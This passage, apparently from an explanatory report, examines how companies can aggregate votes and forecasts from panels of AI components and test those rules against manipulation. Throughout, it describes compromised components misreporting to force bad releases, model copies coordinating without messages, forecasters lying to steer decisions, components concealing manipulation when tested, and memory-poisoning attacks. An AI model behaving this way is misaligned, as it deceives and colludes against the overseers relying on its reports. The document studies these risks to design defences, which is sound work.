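In the experiment closest to the two-night example, people programmed agents to reach a shared target. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, divided 460 participants into 115 groups of four. Each person received 40 coins and could put up to 4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached 80 coins, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they faced a 50% risk of losing it.

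In some groups, participants played directly. In the rest, each participant filled in a table that set an agent's first-round contribution and its later responses to the other group members' average contribution in the previous round. The agent could switch once to a second set of responses, when the common account reached a chosen level. Participants could not change the table during the game.

When players could contribute 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 coins, 91% of the groups that played directly reached the target, but only about half of the groups that used agents did. Groups with agents contributed close to 80 coins on average, but their totals varied much more than those of groups that played directly. When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4 coins, the two kinds of group did not differ significantly in success rate. In this version, groups with agents averaged 91.8 coins in the first game and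 79.9 in a second, surprise game, for which players could reprogram their agents.

A calculation shows how agents can narrowly miss the target. Suppose four agents copy the others' average contribution, rounded to the nearest coin, and start with contributions of 2, 2, 2 and 1. From the second round on, they all contribute 2. After ten rounds, the total is 7 + 9 × 8 = 79, one coin short of the target. A person who saw the total before the last round could add the missing coin.

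Terrucha and colleagues attribute the failures to imprecise programs rather than selfishness. On average, participants whose groups had missed the target in the first game contributed more in the second, while those whose groups had reached it contributed less. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the participants' interests partly conflicted. Each person kept whatever they did not contribute, and the expected payoff was 20 coins whether everyone gave nothing or everyone gave 20 and reached the target. The agents were also fixed tables written by people, not language models that could make new plans.

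An earlier theoretical model by some of the same researchers was more favourable to delegation. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024), delegation raised success rates across a wide range of error probabilities. In that model, people who play directly may make a mistake in every round, while those who delegate can make one only when they select or program the agent. In the experiment, people who played directly could also correct the group's course. Whether a panel should replan after each step therefore depends on whether replanning fixes more errors than it introduces.

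### When a majority holds back on purpose

Components may also share a target that differs from the company's. Suppose all five judge that ten installations tonight are safe and feasible, but three report 4. The median is 4, whatever the other two report. If those two honestly report 10, the mean is 6.4, and they could raise it to 10 by reporting 19 each instead. The median makes such exaggeration useless, so the two can't correct the result.

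A strategyproof median does not help the company when all three components prefer fewer installations. The median then gives the low number they prefer, and none of them has a reason to report a higher one. They do not need to exchange messages, because three copies of one model that acquired the same tendency in training would all report low numbers.

When the schedule is tight, the three can make the company miss its target by reporting low on a single night. Suppose the company can update at most five carts per night and wants ten updated in two nights, so it has to update five each night. If the three report 4 on the first night and 5 on the second, the company ends with nine. By the second night, a report from any component that ten is impossible would be true. The repair fails because three of the first night's proposals were not part of any plan that reached the target.

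The company can guard against three low reports by taking the second-highest of the five numbers instead of the median, but two compromised components can then push the result as high as the rule allows.

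## Which assumptions about human voters fail for AI systems

Economists and political scientists developed most voting theory with human voters in mind. Some of their results apply to AI components unchanged, because the proofs assume nothing about what a voter is. Other results assume that voters have settled preferences, deserve an equal say, decide independently and cast ballots that nobody will grade.

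### Preferences over outcomes

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that most rules for three or more options are open to manipulation. It applies to any voters that do better under some outcomes than others, whatever their beliefs, motives or intelligence. This includes a component whose training favours certain results, for example if a vendor rewards component A whenever the warehouse panel approves a full release. Training then strengthens whatever reports lead to approval, even if A does not understand the rule.

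If the vendor instead rewards A only for matching what inspectors later find in the software, A gains nothing by steering the panel. A designer can therefore sometimes remove the incentive to manipulate by changing the training instead of the rule, which is impossible with human voters. It is hard to check whether this worked, because a component with a preference about the panel's decision may submit the same report in most cases as a component without one.

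When no component has such a preference, a rule built around incentives can be a poor choice. The "surprising popularity" rule picks the answer that gets more support than the voters predicted. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows that this rule can do worse than a majority vote among language models because it tends to get stuck on a wrong option. The paper concludes that the rule does not suit models, which have no incentive to give wrong answers deliberately. This conclusion is reasonable for a trusted panel, but a compromised component may give wrong answers deliberately.

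### Votes that change with the ballot

In *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, Grandi (2018) expected that voting theory's assumption of full rationality would be less of a problem for artificial agents than for people. Experiments with language models give reason to doubt this.

Yang, Dailisan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Voting*, had GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 repeat a vote in which 180 students in Zurich had chosen among 24 city projects. They compared the collective rankings from four kinds of ballot: free approval, approval of exactly five projects, a ranking of five, and ten points to distribute. If the voters' preferences are stable, the four rankings should be similar. On average, about 90% of project pairs kept the same order from one format to another when people voted, compared with 86% for GPT-4 and 73% for LLaMA-2. (The paper reports these results as correlations of 0.81, 0.71 and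 0.45.)

Reversing the list of projects swapped about 60% of the pairs in LLaMA-2's ranking. GPT-4's ranking changed less, but it changed markedly when the researchers reversed the projects' ID numbers. Describing a particular student's interests in the prompt also changed the votes. Each agent gave a convincing reason for its choice, so someone reading individual ballots would not have noticed the effect of the list order.

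Those models are now old, but later studies found similar problems. *Generative AI Voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) measured how well individual choices agreed across ballot formats and reported 97.1% for people, 72.1% for GPT-3.5 and 78.3% for Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B scored higher than GPT-3.5 partly because it tended to choose from a small set of projects.

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) had newer models, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, vote on one another's answers to difficult science questions. When the models could see who had written each answer, GPT-5 voted for its own 88.4% of the time, up from 81.0% with anonymous answers. Ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2% of questions. When the models could see earlier votes, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time instead of 54.1%.

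The winner can stay the same even when the rest of the ranking changes. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) compared three ballot formats in a simulated Chicago referendum with 77 language-model voters. The same policy won under all three, although unlimited approval spread the other votes quite differently. This result is reassuring for a company that needs only one winner, but it comes from a single round of voting.

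### Several orderings inside one model

These shifts might be random noise around one underlying preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this with seven open-weight models. Each model compared every pair of 50 items many times, with four wordings of the question and both orders of the pair. The items were jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives, or people a driverless car might hit.

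Their test uses a property that choices must have if they come from a single ordering with independent noise. If a model chooses *x* over *y* 70% of the time and *y* over *z* 60% of the time, it should choose *x* over *z* at least 70% of the time. The models violated this too often for chance to explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. In the driverless-car task, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

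Chawla and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which each answer comes from one of several consistent orderings, drawn at random. On the driverless-car questions, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Gemma 4's number was 3.1 on jokes, so an AI system that is stable on one subject may not be stable on another. The larger numbers are uncertain because, in tests on artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five. The results describe behaviour and do not show that an AI system contains separate sets of values.

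A component like this may have no single sincere report. Suppose that on each run it ranks the options in one of three orders, with equal probability: full, staged, hold; staged, hold, full; or hold, full, staged. If the company asks about each pair many times, "full" beats "staged", "staged" beats "hold" and "hold" beats "full", each in about two-thirds of the answers. One component then produces the same cycle that earlier took a panel of three. Asking for a complete ranking in a single run avoids the contradiction, but the ranking the company gets is random.

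Some apparent preferences exist only because voters have to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 language models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, mattered more. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48.2% to 100% of cases. Excluding these neutral answers often made the remaining ones better predictors of the models' choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because few definite choices remained.

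### Choosing a rule for unstable voters

Strategyproofness is meaningless for a component with no stable preference, because the definition compares outcomes by how highly the component rates them. A safe quota does not depend on preferences, but its guarantee assumes that the honest components agree, and they agree less often when their preferences are unstable.

Letting AI systems abstain gives the company better information, but the voting rule must specify how abstentions count. Suppose five systems review a bad release. Three honest systems abstain, a fourth honest system votes no, and a compromised system votes yes. The release fails if the company requires three yes votes, but passes if it requires only half of the votes cast. Requiring a fixed number of yes votes therefore protects better against a forced release, although abstentions then make good releases harder to pass.

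The ballot format that models use most consistently may also be easy to exploit. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was most consistent when it distributed ten points among the options, and they suggest this format for language models. Suppose four honest reviewers each give "staged" 4 points, "full" 3 and "hold" 3. "Staged" leads "full" 16 to 12, but one compromised reviewer can give all ten points to "full", which then wins 22 to 16. Under plurality voting, "staged" would have won four votes to one.

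Telling a model what to prefer does not reliably make it act on those preferences. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of 16 values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. A few models then followed their rankings more closely, but many followed them less closely. The same problem could affect the voting benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, which also writes a preference ranking into the prompt. The benchmark includes a plain instruction to vote sincerely, so a tester can check whether a model follows the assigned ranking before measuring how well it manipulates.

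### Equal treatment is optional

Voters in an election are owed equal treatment, but the designer of a panel of AI systems can choose whether to treat the systems equally. *From Debate to Decision*, for example, proves that its weighted average treats components alike when their weights are equal, and the designer sets those weights.

A company can therefore let one trusted component decide alone. This is strategyproof, because that component's report always becomes the decision and the others have no influence, but it also creates a single point of failure. A middle option is to require the trusted component's approval together with some of the other votes. The table assumes that the trusted component, A, is right 95% of the time, four others are each right 60% of the time, and all five err independently. If A is compromised, it votes for every bad release and against every good one.

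| Votes needed for a release | Bad release passes, A honest | Bad release passes, A compromised | Good release passes, A honest | Good release passes, A compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 5% | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| A and at least two others | 3% | 52% | 78% | 0% |
| A and at least three others | 1% | 18% | 45% | 0% |
| Any three of the five | 20% | 52% | 80% | 48% |

Compared with a simple majority, requiring approval from A and two others cuts the share of bad releases that pass from 20% to 3%, and lowers the share of good releases that pass by only two percentage points. If A is compromised, it can force a bad release no more often than under majority rule. However, A can block every release. Like a plain quota, the rule is strategyproof.

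### Difficulty as a defence

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested that a rule might be safe in practice if working out a successful manipulation took too long, but for many rules it doesn't. Conitzer and Sandholm summarise the early results in *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard*. Under plurality, Borda and Minimax, a voter who knows the other ballots can quickly find a ballot that makes its preferred option win, if one exists.

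Under Borda, the voter ranks its preferred option first, then the others from fewest existing points to most. In the earlier steering-fault example, this puts "patch" last and makes "rewrite" win.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that the problem is NP-hard for a version of Copeland's rule with a special tie-break. This means no known method solves every case in manageable time as the number of options grows. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for instant runoff in 1991.

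Conitzer and Sandholm showed how to add this difficulty to other rules. Their method pairs off the options, eliminates the loser of each two-way vote, and applies the usual rule to the survivors. In the cases used in their proof, many of these contests are tied until the manipulator votes, so its ballot decides them all. With 30 such contests, there are over a billion possible sets of survivors, and the manipulator has to find one that lets its favourite win. Drawing the pairs at random after the vote makes the problem even harder.

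The difficulty of computing a manipulation protects a small panel very little. Walsh (2008) points out in *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* that a computer can try every possible vote when the number of options is limited. Five options allow only 120 rankings. Ten allow about 3.6 million, which a program testing a million per second would finish in about four seconds. Walsh also notes that unequal weights can make manipulating Borda NP-hard, but three components ranking four options have only 24³ = 13,824 combinations of ballots to try.

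Even with long lists, NP-hardness describes only the hardest cases, and typical ones may be easy. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz proved that when every ranking is equally likely, the share of manipulable cases cannot shrink very fast as voters and options are added, unless the rule is close to one that nobody can manipulate, such as a dictatorship. A manipulator that tries random ballots therefore has a reasonable chance of finding a manipulable case.

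More than twenty years ago, Conitzer and Sandholm gave two reasons to worry more about software voters than human ones. An expert has to write a voting strategy only once, and anyone can then copy it to many agents. Software also has more computing power for finding manipulations. Conitzer and Sandholm expected such agents to vote strategically without human irrationality. The unstable language models described above don't fit that expectation, but a model that reasons poorly about voting can still write and run a short program that tries all 120 rankings.

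### What neural networks learned to exploit

The experiments by Holliday and colleagues are direct evidence that difficult problems can have useful approximate solutions. One of the eight rules they tested was Nanson's, which repeatedly eliminates every option with a below-average Borda score. Manipulating it is NP-hard when the number of options can grow, but a network can gain on average without solving every case, and networks learned to manipulate it profitably in two of the three kinds of simulated election.

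In the same two kinds of election, networks given only which option beat which in pairwise votes could still manipulate all eight rules, though their gains varied greatly. Under instant runoff, networks given only the option that would win if everyone voted sincerely achieved 30% to 40% of the gain available to an ideal manipulator. Under Minimax and Split Cycle, this information barely helped. A company that uses instant runoff should therefore avoid publishing even a predicted winner before the vote.

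In the third kind of election, each voter preferred options closer to its own position on a two-dimensional map. There, even the best networks could not profitably manipulate Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle. These results support using Minimax or Split Cycle for a panel that must rank several options. However, the elections had at most six options, only one voter manipulated at a time, and the networks were small compared with modern language models.

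### Copies that coordinate without messages

Voting theory usually assumes that each voter decides separately, so forming a coalition requires communication and trust. Copies of one model may need neither, because a copy that can identify others with the same instructions and information can predict that they will reach the same conclusion.

In the original plurality vote, C and D could change the result from "full" to "staged" only if both switched their votes. If they are copies of each other, each can reason that the other will switch too, so they can act as a coalition without communicating.

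Copies have more difficulty coordinating on different actions than on the same one. Suppose exactly one of two copies must change its vote. If each changes independently with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one does is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. A visible difference, such as a component number in the prompt, solves the problem because the copies can all infer that the one with the lowest number should act. Omitting such labels removes this signal but does not stop copies from making the same move.

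No published experiment seems to have tested whether copies of a language model coordinate votes in this way, but the possibility is still a reason to prefer rules that resist coalitions. In a quota vote between two options, a group can change the result only if some member votes against the option it prefers, and that member then gets a worse outcome. The median has the same property when preferences are single-peaked, but plurality and Borda lack it.

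Isolating the copies from one another would not prevent this kind of coordination. The isolation may also fail if the copies find a channel that the company's engineers overlooked.

### Running and training a voter again

A company can have the same component vote nine times with no memory of its earlier votes, which an election official cannot do with a citizen. The company can also change the order of the options each time. If a component chooses "hold" over "release" in 60% of runs, "hold" will be the most common answer in nine independent runs 73% of the time. Repetition makes the component's answer more stable, but it cannot correct an error that the component makes on most runs.

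The company can also retrain a component, but rewarding it whenever the panel adopts its recommendation teaches it to win votes, either by predicting the majority or by persuading it. The networks that learned to manipulate elections did so because they were trained to treat the ballots that benefited the voter most as correct. Rewarding a component for the accuracy of its own report avoids this incentive, as long as the company can find out what the right report was.

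### How scoring can distort a recommendation

For a simple forecast, suitable scoring rules exist. Suppose a component gives a probability *p* that a repair will succeed. Under the logarithmic score, it receives log *p* if the repair succeeds and log(1 − *p*) if it fails. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

$$q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is highest when *p* equals *q*. The component therefore does best by reporting its true estimate.

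Scoring forecasts by accuracy can reward a harmful forecast when the forecast affects what happens. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. In one group of patients, 90% die without extra care and 20% die with it. A forecast just above 70% leads to extra care, so it is far from the resulting death rate of 20%. A forecast of exactly 70% leads to no extra care and is closer to the resulting 90%, so it gets the best score even though more patients die.

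The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and choose the better option. But it will see the result of only the option it chooses. Hudson explains the problem with an example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, applied here to the warehouse. Patching the steering software has a 50% chance of success, and rewriting it has a 25% chance. The company chooses the repair with the higher forecast and scores only that repair's forecast.

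| Forecast for patching | Forecast for rewriting | Repair chosen | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (true) | 25% (true) | patching | −0.69 |
| 20% (false) | 25% (true) | rewriting | −0.56 |

The component gets a better score by making patching look bad, because the company then chooses to rewrite, and the result of rewriting is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie, since the company never tries the patch. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the company always takes the action that looks best.

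One remedy is to choose at random, giving every action some chance. If the company takes action *a* with probability π<sub>a</sub>, it can divide the score for that action by π<sub>a</sub>. The expected total is then

$$\sum_a \pi_a \cdot \frac{s_a}{\pi_a} = \sum_a s_a,$$

where *s<sub>a</sub>* is the expected score of the forecast for action *a*. The component can no longer gain by influencing the choice. But the company must sometimes take actions that it believes are bad, and a 1% chance multiplies the score by 100, so a few rare cases dominate the results.

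Another remedy is to let the component choose the action and reward it in proportion to how good the outcome is. The company must then assign a number to every outcome it cares about, a task it hoped to avoid by scoring forecasts.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Hudson proves that a company can always take the best action if it scores two or more forecasters jointly. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others:

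$$S_i = s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s_j.$$

The scores always add up to zero. For each action, the company uses the most favourable forecast it has received, and then takes the action that looks best. With two forecasters, the proof works as follows:

1. In equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing its reports alone, both expect a score of zero. Each can secure at least zero by copying the other, and their scores add up to zero.
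2. Suppose a false forecast makes the chosen action look better than the best action really is. The other forecaster can report the truth about the chosen action without changing the choice, and earn a positive score. This contradicts step 1.
3. Suppose a forecaster makes the best action look worse than it is. The other can report the truth, which makes the company take that action, and again earn a positive score.
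4. In equilibrium, both forecasters therefore report the truth about the best action, and the company takes it.

In the repair example, suppose one forecaster gives patching a 20% chance and the other gives it 50%. The company uses the 50% forecast and patches the software. The false forecast of 20% has an expected accuracy score of −0.92 and the true forecast of 50% has one of −0.69, so the liar's joint score is −0.22 and the honest forecaster's is +0.22.

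The theorem applies only in equilibrium, and only if every forecaster has the true probabilities and optimizes only for its score. Honesty is strictly better only for the action that the company takes. For the others, a forecaster just gains nothing by lying. If the company also wants honest forecasts for those, it can choose at random among the actions it finds acceptable, excluding dangerous ones. Averaging the forecasts for each action also works with two forecasters, but not always with three, because one may be unable to correct the other two. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scores of this form can work if the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike.

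Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight possible actions. With ordinary training, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action but much less accurate across all eight, because they steered the decision towards predictable results. Both kinds of accuracy kept rising with zero-sum scoring, and so did the value of the decisions. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. The experiment used an artificial environment, so it does not show how well the method would work with language models and real decisions.

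The method also gives a compromised forecaster considerable power. Because the company uses the most favourable forecast for each action, an attacker can get a dangerous plan adopted by forecasting a 100% chance of success, and the attacker's score suffers only after the plan is adopted. Averaging two forecasts is not much safer. If the honest forecaster gives the dangerous plan 10% and patching 50%, the attacker can report 100% and 0%, and the dangerous plan wins with an average of 55% to 25%.

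The proof also assumes that each forecaster changes its report while the other's stays fixed. If two copies of one model each expect the other to make the same change, every shared forecast earns both zero, and neither has a reason to prefer the truth. Hudson successfully trained networks against their own forecasts, but each training step held the opposing forecast fixed. In operation, two copies may not treat each other's forecasts as fixed, so a company that scores forecasters jointly should use different models.

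## Testing a rule before relying on it

A company that keeps its panel's past reports can test how its aggregation rule responds to manipulation. It can replay past decisions, changing one thing at a time, and check whether the result changes.

1. Draw past decisions at random, and mark the option that later proved worst in each.
2. Replay the original reports and check that the software gives the recorded result, including any tie-break.
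3. Replace one component's report with every possible report, leaving the others unchanged. Repeat for each component.
4. Do the same for every pair of components.
5. Add a copy of each component in turn.
6. Add a slight variation of each option in turn.
7. If the rule compares options two at a time, try every order.
8. Swap one component for a model that always pushes in the same direction, and run the panel again on many cases.

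Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, so each of the five components has 24 possible ballots. Step 3 therefore takes 5 × 24 = 120 evaluations per decision, and step 4 takes 10 × 24² = 5,760. Replaying 200 decisions takes about 1.2 million evaluations, which is little work for a computer. With seven options, step 4 alone would take 254 million evaluations per decision, so the company would have to test a sample.

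For each component and each pair of components, the company records how often it is pivotal, meaning that changing its report would change the decision. It also records how far it can move the result and whether it can force the worst option. In a majority vote among five independent reviewers that are each right 70% of the time, each reviewer is pivotal in 26% of decisions. A component that is pivotal much more often than the others has more power than the company probably intended. The company should change the reports from all copies of one model together, because changing one at a time hides their joint power.

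The replay assumes that the other reports stay the same. If the components read one another's answers, the company has to run the models again.

### The warehouse decision replayed

The warehouse panel ranked three plans, so there are six possible ballots. Testing them all takes 30 evaluations for single components and 360 for pairs. Suppose inspectors later found a braking fault that makes "full" the worst plan. Ties still go to the plan listed first in the order full, staged, hold. When plans tie for elimination, instant runoff eliminates the one listed last.

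| Rule | Original result | Ballots that change it, out of 30 | Who can force "full" alone | Ballots that benefit the component casting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | full | 10 | "full" already wins | 2, both from E |
| Borda | staged | 16 | C, D or E | 0 |
| Instant runoff | hold | 15 | C, D or E | 4, from A and B |
| Pairwise majority | staged | 16 | C, D or E | 0 |
| Four votes needed, otherwise hold | hold | 0 | nobody | 0 |

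Under both Borda and pairwise majority, an attacker who controls C, D or E can force the worst plan. The company would miss this if it checked only whether a system can get a plan it prefers by lying about its ranking, because both rules pass that test. Under Borda, C could even cause the worst outcome by accident. If it ranks "staged" last to help "hold", all three plans get 5 points and "full", the worst plan, wins the tie.

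The quota of four withstands any single altered ballot, but testing altered pairs shows that any two of C, D and E can join A and B to release the software on every cart. This happens in 12 of the 360 evaluations. The company should also replay cases in which a full release was right, because a rule that nearly always returns "hold" will look safe if it is tested only on faulty releases.

Adding components or options gives a different order of merit.

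| Rule | Added copy that changes the result | Added version of a plan that changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | C or D: hold wins | A second "full", if A and B each prefer a different version: hold wins |
| Borda | None | A version ranked just below the original: a second "full" makes full win, a second "hold" makes hold win |
| Instant runoff | A or B: full wins; E: staged wins | None |
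| Pairwise majority | None | None |
| Four votes needed, otherwise hold | None | None |

Changing the order of the two-way votes doesn't change the winner with the original ballots. But if C reports the ranking hold, full, staged, the ballots form a cycle and the order decides the winner. One compromised component and a manager who sets the order could then work together to get any of the three plans chosen, so the company should also test changes to the ballots and the order together.

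For the speed limit, the company needs to test only the lowest and highest permitted reports, because neither the mean nor the median can fall when a report rises. If the permitted range is 0 to 15 km/h, one altered report can move the median from 7 to anywhere between 5 and 10, and the mean from 8 to anywhere between 5.2 and 10.2. Two altered reports can raise the median to 14 but the mean only to 12.2. The median is therefore no safer than the mean unless the company accepts a wider range. If reports could be as high as 60 km/h, one altered report could raise the mean to 19.2 but the median still only to 10.

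The replay should use the panel's real size and tie-breaking rule. In the experiments by Holliday and colleagues, Stable Voting, a relative of Split Cycle, was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10, when two options can tie. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) cites the theoretical result that the share of cases one voter can manipulate approaches zero as the number of voters grows, but a panel of five is too small to rely on this result.

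### Swapping in a hostile component

Replacing reports one by one shows the worst an attacker could do. Testers can also replace a model with a hostile one to measure how much accuracy the panel loses in practice, including losses from the hostile model's influence on the others.

Stan and Napoletano (2026) ran such a test in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices*, using three small language models that discussed whether claims were true. They replaced one or two of the models with adversaries that argued for the wrong answer while appearing to take part normally.

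| Rule | No adversary | One of three | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| Synthesiser | 71.8% | 56.1% | 48.3% |
| Learned weights | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |

The weights are learned from cases with known answers, and about 25 cases were enough. When each component casts a single vote, its weight is ln(*μ*/(1 − *μ*)), where *μ* is the estimated probability that the component is right. The weight is negative when *μ* is below one half, so a vote from a component that is usually wrong counts against the answer it supports. Accuracy could therefore rise when an adversary joined.

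Learned weights lose their advantage if the adversaries behave well until the company has set the weights. With two such adversaries, accuracy fell to 17%, below the majority vote's 37%. When the adversaries were already hostile in a fifth of the cases used to set the weights, accuracy was 45%. A company that uses learned weights should therefore make the swap both before and after setting them.

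Stan and Napoletano also describe several mistakes that can spoil a test of this kind:

- The adversary may not attack. When they told a model to defend a particular wrong option, it ignored the instruction in about 75% of one dataset's questions. Letting it choose its own wrong answer worked much better.
- The adversary may speak too often. One version repeated its proposal in every round, which made the learned weights look almost perfect, at 99.6% accuracy.
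- The tie-break may favour the attacker. Breaking ties alphabetically happened to match the adversaries' choices and lowered one method's accuracy from about 75% to 64%.
- The sample may be unusual. The first 100 cases gave an accuracy of 90%, while random samples of 100 averaged 73.5%.

### What a sampled test can show

A company cannot try every text that a component might send to a synthesiser, but it can keep the other reports fixed, replace one with many misleading texts, and run the synthesiser several times on each. A single success proves that the attack is possible. Repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it is impossible, because an untried text might still work.

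If *n* randomly chosen texts all fail, the company can be 95% confident that the success rate for texts of that kind is below about 3/*n*. After 300 failures, the limit is 1%. But an attacker with a copy of the synthesiser can also try 300 texts in advance and send only the best one. If 1% of them work, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

Small samples can mislead even about ordinary attacks. *SMSR* (2026) tests a defence that votes over repeated runs to counter false entries planted in an agent's memory. The attack succeeded in two of 15 runs (13.3%), but in 37.8% of 450 runs. These results are compatible, because two successes in 15 runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

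The same experiment shows why a test has to include the software that counts the answers. When the software counted identical wordings instead of verdicts, the attack succeeded in 14 of the same 15 runs (93.3%). The false answers won the vote despite being a minority, because they repeated one specific claim in similar words while the honest answers were all phrased differently.

Searching for a harmful report is a stronger test of a rule than trying reports at random. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied a robot that learns what two people want by watching them act. They used a program to search for actions by which one person could mislead the robot to their own advantage. It found some when the other person had one set of goals, but none when those goals were different. Because the program finds only approximate solutions, its failure to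 find any in the second case does not prove that honest behaviour was best.

A firm limit therefore has to come from the design, for example from a separate sealed vote. Sampling can still help the company compare two prompts or two models for the same job.

### A benchmark for strategic voting

A replay shows which ballots would benefit a component, but not whether the component can find them. The June 2026 benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues is designed to measure this. A language model receives a preference ranking, the voting rule, the tie-break and the other four ballots, then submits a ballot. A program tries every valid ballot and records which ones improve the result for the model and which are best for it.

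The benchmark has 600 elections, covering five rules and three to five options. In half of them, the model can gain by voting insincerely. Each election comes in four versions, which instruct the model to vote sincerely, get the best result, remember that honest voting matters, or act as an expert in voting theory. Testing four models would produce 9,600 answers.

Until there are model results, the paper's scores for three simple strategies show how to read them.

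| Measure | Always sincere | Random valid ballot | Exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a profitable manipulation, if one exists | 0% | 22.0% | 100% |
| Finds the best manipulation, if one exists | 0% | 20.8% | 100% |
| Votes insincerely without gaining, although it could gain | 0% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Votes insincerely when no gain is possible | 0% | 92.8% | 0% |
| Submits an invalid ballot | 0% | 0% | 0% |

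A model that finds a profitable ballot 22% of the time is therefore doing no better than chance. The chance level differs between rules:

| Rule | Random ballot gains | Random ballot gives the best result | Average gain from the best ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 26.9% | 26.1% | 1.32 places |
| Borda | 12.8% | 12.1% | 1.32 places |
| Approval | 18.7% | 17.9% | 1.10 places |
| Instant runoff | 29.9% | 28.9% | 1.32 places |
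| Pairwise majority | 21.7% | 18.7% | 1.25 places |

The gain is how many places the winner moves up in the model's own ranking. These figures cover only the elections in which a gain is possible.

Under plurality, the benchmark counts a model as insincere if it keeps its favourite first but swaps two lower options, even though the swap cannot affect the result. This inflates the figure for needless manipulation. The benchmark also has only 60 manipulable elections per rule, so a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

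A company could run the benchmark on its own components and compare how they vote under different instructions. A model that manipulates well when asked to get the best result, but votes sincerely when told to, is able to manipulate and might do so if it had a reason. The benchmark also shows the model all the other ballots, so a company that keeps votes sealed should expect manipulation to be less successful.

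The separate measures are useful because language models sometimes misreport to their own disadvantage. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied agents that submit preference rankings to a rule that assigns them partners. Under one rule, the Boston mechanism, agents that misreported got partners they preferred. Under a more complicated rule, EADA, misreporting often left them worse off, even when successful manipulation should have been possible.

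### Signs of manipulation in records

Once the panel is in use, its records may show signs of manipulation. Each sign can also have an innocent cause, so a suspicious pattern is a reason to test further before removing a component.

One sign of manipulation is that a component gives extreme reports only when they can change the result. The company can use the other components' reports to identify those cases, then compare the component's reports in them with its reports in the rest. An honest component might show the same pattern, because close votes tend to involve difficult cases, in which honest reviewers also give unusual answers. To distinguish manipulation from the effect of difficult cases, the company can submit the same case twice and change only what the prompt says about the voting rule. A component that judges only the software should not change its report, although a model that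 recognises the test may hide its behaviour.

Another sign is agreement beyond what shared training explains, though agreement alone proves little. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, trained five different kinds of classifier separately, each on its own random 60% of the available features. Their reported probabilities still had average correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 on three datasets. Much of this agreement may come from the classifiers being right, so the company should check how often two components make the same error, and whether this happens more often when the error benefits them both.

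Debate records offer more detail, such as which models give way to each other. In Stan and Napoletano's test on general-knowledge questions, pairs of adversaries gave way to each other 34 times and to the correct answer 6 times. But two honest models that share a mistake would also tend to support each other. A sudden change in a component's pattern of errors can also be a warning, though an ordinary model update or a new kind of case could cause it too.

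If a component's accuracy drops as the stakes rise, it may be saving its bad reports for the decisions that matter. The drop may also occur because important cases are often harder, or by chance, because there are usually few of them. A component that is right 90% of the time has a 4% chance of getting at least 5 of 20 important cases wrong. With five such components, all independent, the chance that at least one does this is about 20%. To test for manipulation, the company can compare components on the same cases, or change only the stated stakes and ask again.

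### Choosing a rule

The choice depends on the kind of decision and on the manipulator the company fears most. Every option leaves some exposure, and the median's exposure depends on the measure used. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) compares two measures for preferences that need not have a single peak. Among rules of Moulin's type, the median is one of the most manipulable when measured by how many preferences could ever reward a lie, but the most resistant when measured by how many other reports a component must know before it can lie without risk. Under the median in a panel of five, a component must know three of the other four reports.

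In the table, *f* is the number of compromised components and *n* the size of the panel.

| Decision | Feared manipulator | Rule | Remaining exposure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Up to *f* compromised components | Sealed votes with a quota above *f* and no higher than *n* − *f* | Honest mistakes, and errors that the models share | Reverse every set of *f* votes |
| One of several plans | A component with its own preference | Minimax or Split Cycle, with sealed ballots | Some rankings still reward a lie | Try every ballot for each component and pair |
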